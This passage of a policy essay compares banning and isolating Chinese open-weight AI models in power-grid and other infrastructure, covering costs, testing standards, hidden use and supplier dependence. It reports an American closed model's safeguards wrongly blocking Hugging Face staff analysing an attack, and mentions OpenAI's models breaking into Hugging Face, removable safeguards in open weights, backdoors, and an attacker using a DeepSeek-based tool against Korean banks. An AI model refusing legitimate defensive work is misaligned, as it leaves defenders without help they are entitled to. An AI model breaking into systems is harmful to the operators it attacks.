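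MacCarthy's approach could also become a ban on the best open models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, so a tester would have to judge a model without them. A strict limit on hacking ability might then exclude every advanced open-weight model, including American ones. That may be defensible policy, but it isn't the neutral market access he wants.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, agrees that an immediate ban would fail because nobody can recall the weights. It proposes that the government publish test results, turn them into standards, and then restrict particular models, developers or uses on that basis. The standards would start as voluntary guidance and become binding through procurement contracts, as US rules on protecting sensitive data did. The author estimates that the testing would cost $60 million a year.

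By setting a common standard, this proposal would also put pressure on cloud providers to check the Chinese models they host. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A utility therefore cannot assume that a large American host has checked its Chinese model.

Restricting AI models by use fits the evidence on infrastructure well, because the harm a model can do depends heavily on what it is connected to. But the author concedes that the line between critical and ordinary uses is unstable, since code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a new review whenever an operator gives a model more data or another tool.

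The author also lists backdoors among the things that tests can measure, which is optimistic given the limits of current scanners. The proposed standards also cover political bias, and the author expects every current Chinese model to fail that test. Political bias could matter a great deal in a chatbot that answers questions about history but hardly at all in a program that sorts power cuts, so a single standard for all uses might exclude Chinese models for reasons unrelated to the grid.

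Some of the pressure to exclude Chinese models is unrelated to user safety. US agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by harvesting billions of fragments of their output, which the House chairmen call theft. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, denies the accusation. Even if it is true, copying does not make a model more likely to sabotage an electricity grid. MacCarthy would send such disputes to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. Isolation is not intended to restore an American developer's lost advantage and would not do so.

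### Whether a ban pushes use out of sight

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions move AI use to places where nobody can audit it. Engineers can run small models on an ordinary laptop, and a ban gives them a reason not to disclose it. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

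The survey is only loosely relevant because it covered public chatbots rather than downloaded weights, and it counted suspected use as well as use backed by evidence. It also shows that employees break company rules, but not that a national ban would lead them to break more. Regulators can inspect and fine utilities, so a utility is unlikely to hide a model that runs its dispatch desk.

Gomes prefers to keep open weights available and build safeguards into the hardware that runs them, but also expects restrictions to cause less hidden use if people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. The second point is more useful to an infrastructure regulator. It also applies to isolation, because an isolated assistant that works poorly encourages unapproved use too. Under either policy, a government will learn more about what operators run if it lets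 them report a Chinese model without immediate punishment and gives them time to replace it.

### What each policy costs

| | Banning Chinese models | Isolating them |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Operators pay for other models or use less capable free ones | The weights are usually free, but operators pay for servers, testing and staff |
| Capability | Operators lose most of the best open-weight models | Operators keep them, without live support or web access |
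| Removal | Months of work for a model built deeply into other software | None at first, but a later ban could waste the investment |
| Dependence | More reliance on a few American suppliers | Less reliance on any model developer, but still some on foreign chips |

Price matters more to Airbnb than to an electricity operator. The House committees found that no American developer matched the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. That saves Airbnb a lot of money at 80,000 exchanges a day, but would save much less for a regional operator with 1,000 fault reports a day. Most of the operator's isolation costs, such as servers and staff who test updates, stay the same however few reports it handles. A small operator could therefore spend more on isolating a free Chinese model than it would save by choosing one.

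Capability is the better reason to want a Chinese model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A ban would leave operators with fewer good models to run themselves, although a weaker model may sort fault reports well enough.

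Replacing a model usually costs less than replacing telecoms equipment, but it still takes considerable work. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. An operator that records what each model does and keeps a tested substitute could switch much faster. Governments could reduce the burden by banning new installations first and giving operators a deadline to replace existing ones.

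A ban also strengthens the companies that remain. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said the leading closed developers were "already a duopoly" in revenue and accused them of wanting the government to remove their open-source rivals. An industry letter against restricting open models was signed by 179 companies, and later by OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but supports measures against Chinese companies that copy American models. All of these companies have money at stake, so their positions are weak evidence about security.

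Relying on a few suppliers is a real risk, though. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, American customers lost them as well. A European operator barred from Chinese models would depend even more on companies subject to US government orders if it used hosted services. But it could instead take an open-weight model from Mistral, Google, Nvidia or another non-Chinese developer and isolate it in the same way as a Chinese one. The operator would give up some capability but have a copy that no government could switch off.

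### Attackers can use the same models

Neither policy stops a criminal or a hostile state from downloading open weights and using them to attack infrastructure. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool that finds security weaknesses and ran on a DeepSeek model.

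South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than a year and a half earlier. Extending that restriction to the banks, or isolating any DeepSeek models they used, would not have affected the attacker, who didn't need a bank's permission to run the model. The banks needed ordinary defences, such as fixing flaws quickly and letting outsiders reach fewer systems.

A ban could make defence harder. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack. The model's safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Suppliers of closed models could solve this by relaxing their safeguards for vetted defenders. Until they do, a utility may have good reason to keep a Chinese model on an isolated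 machine for analysing attacks, even if it would never give that model access to its control systems.
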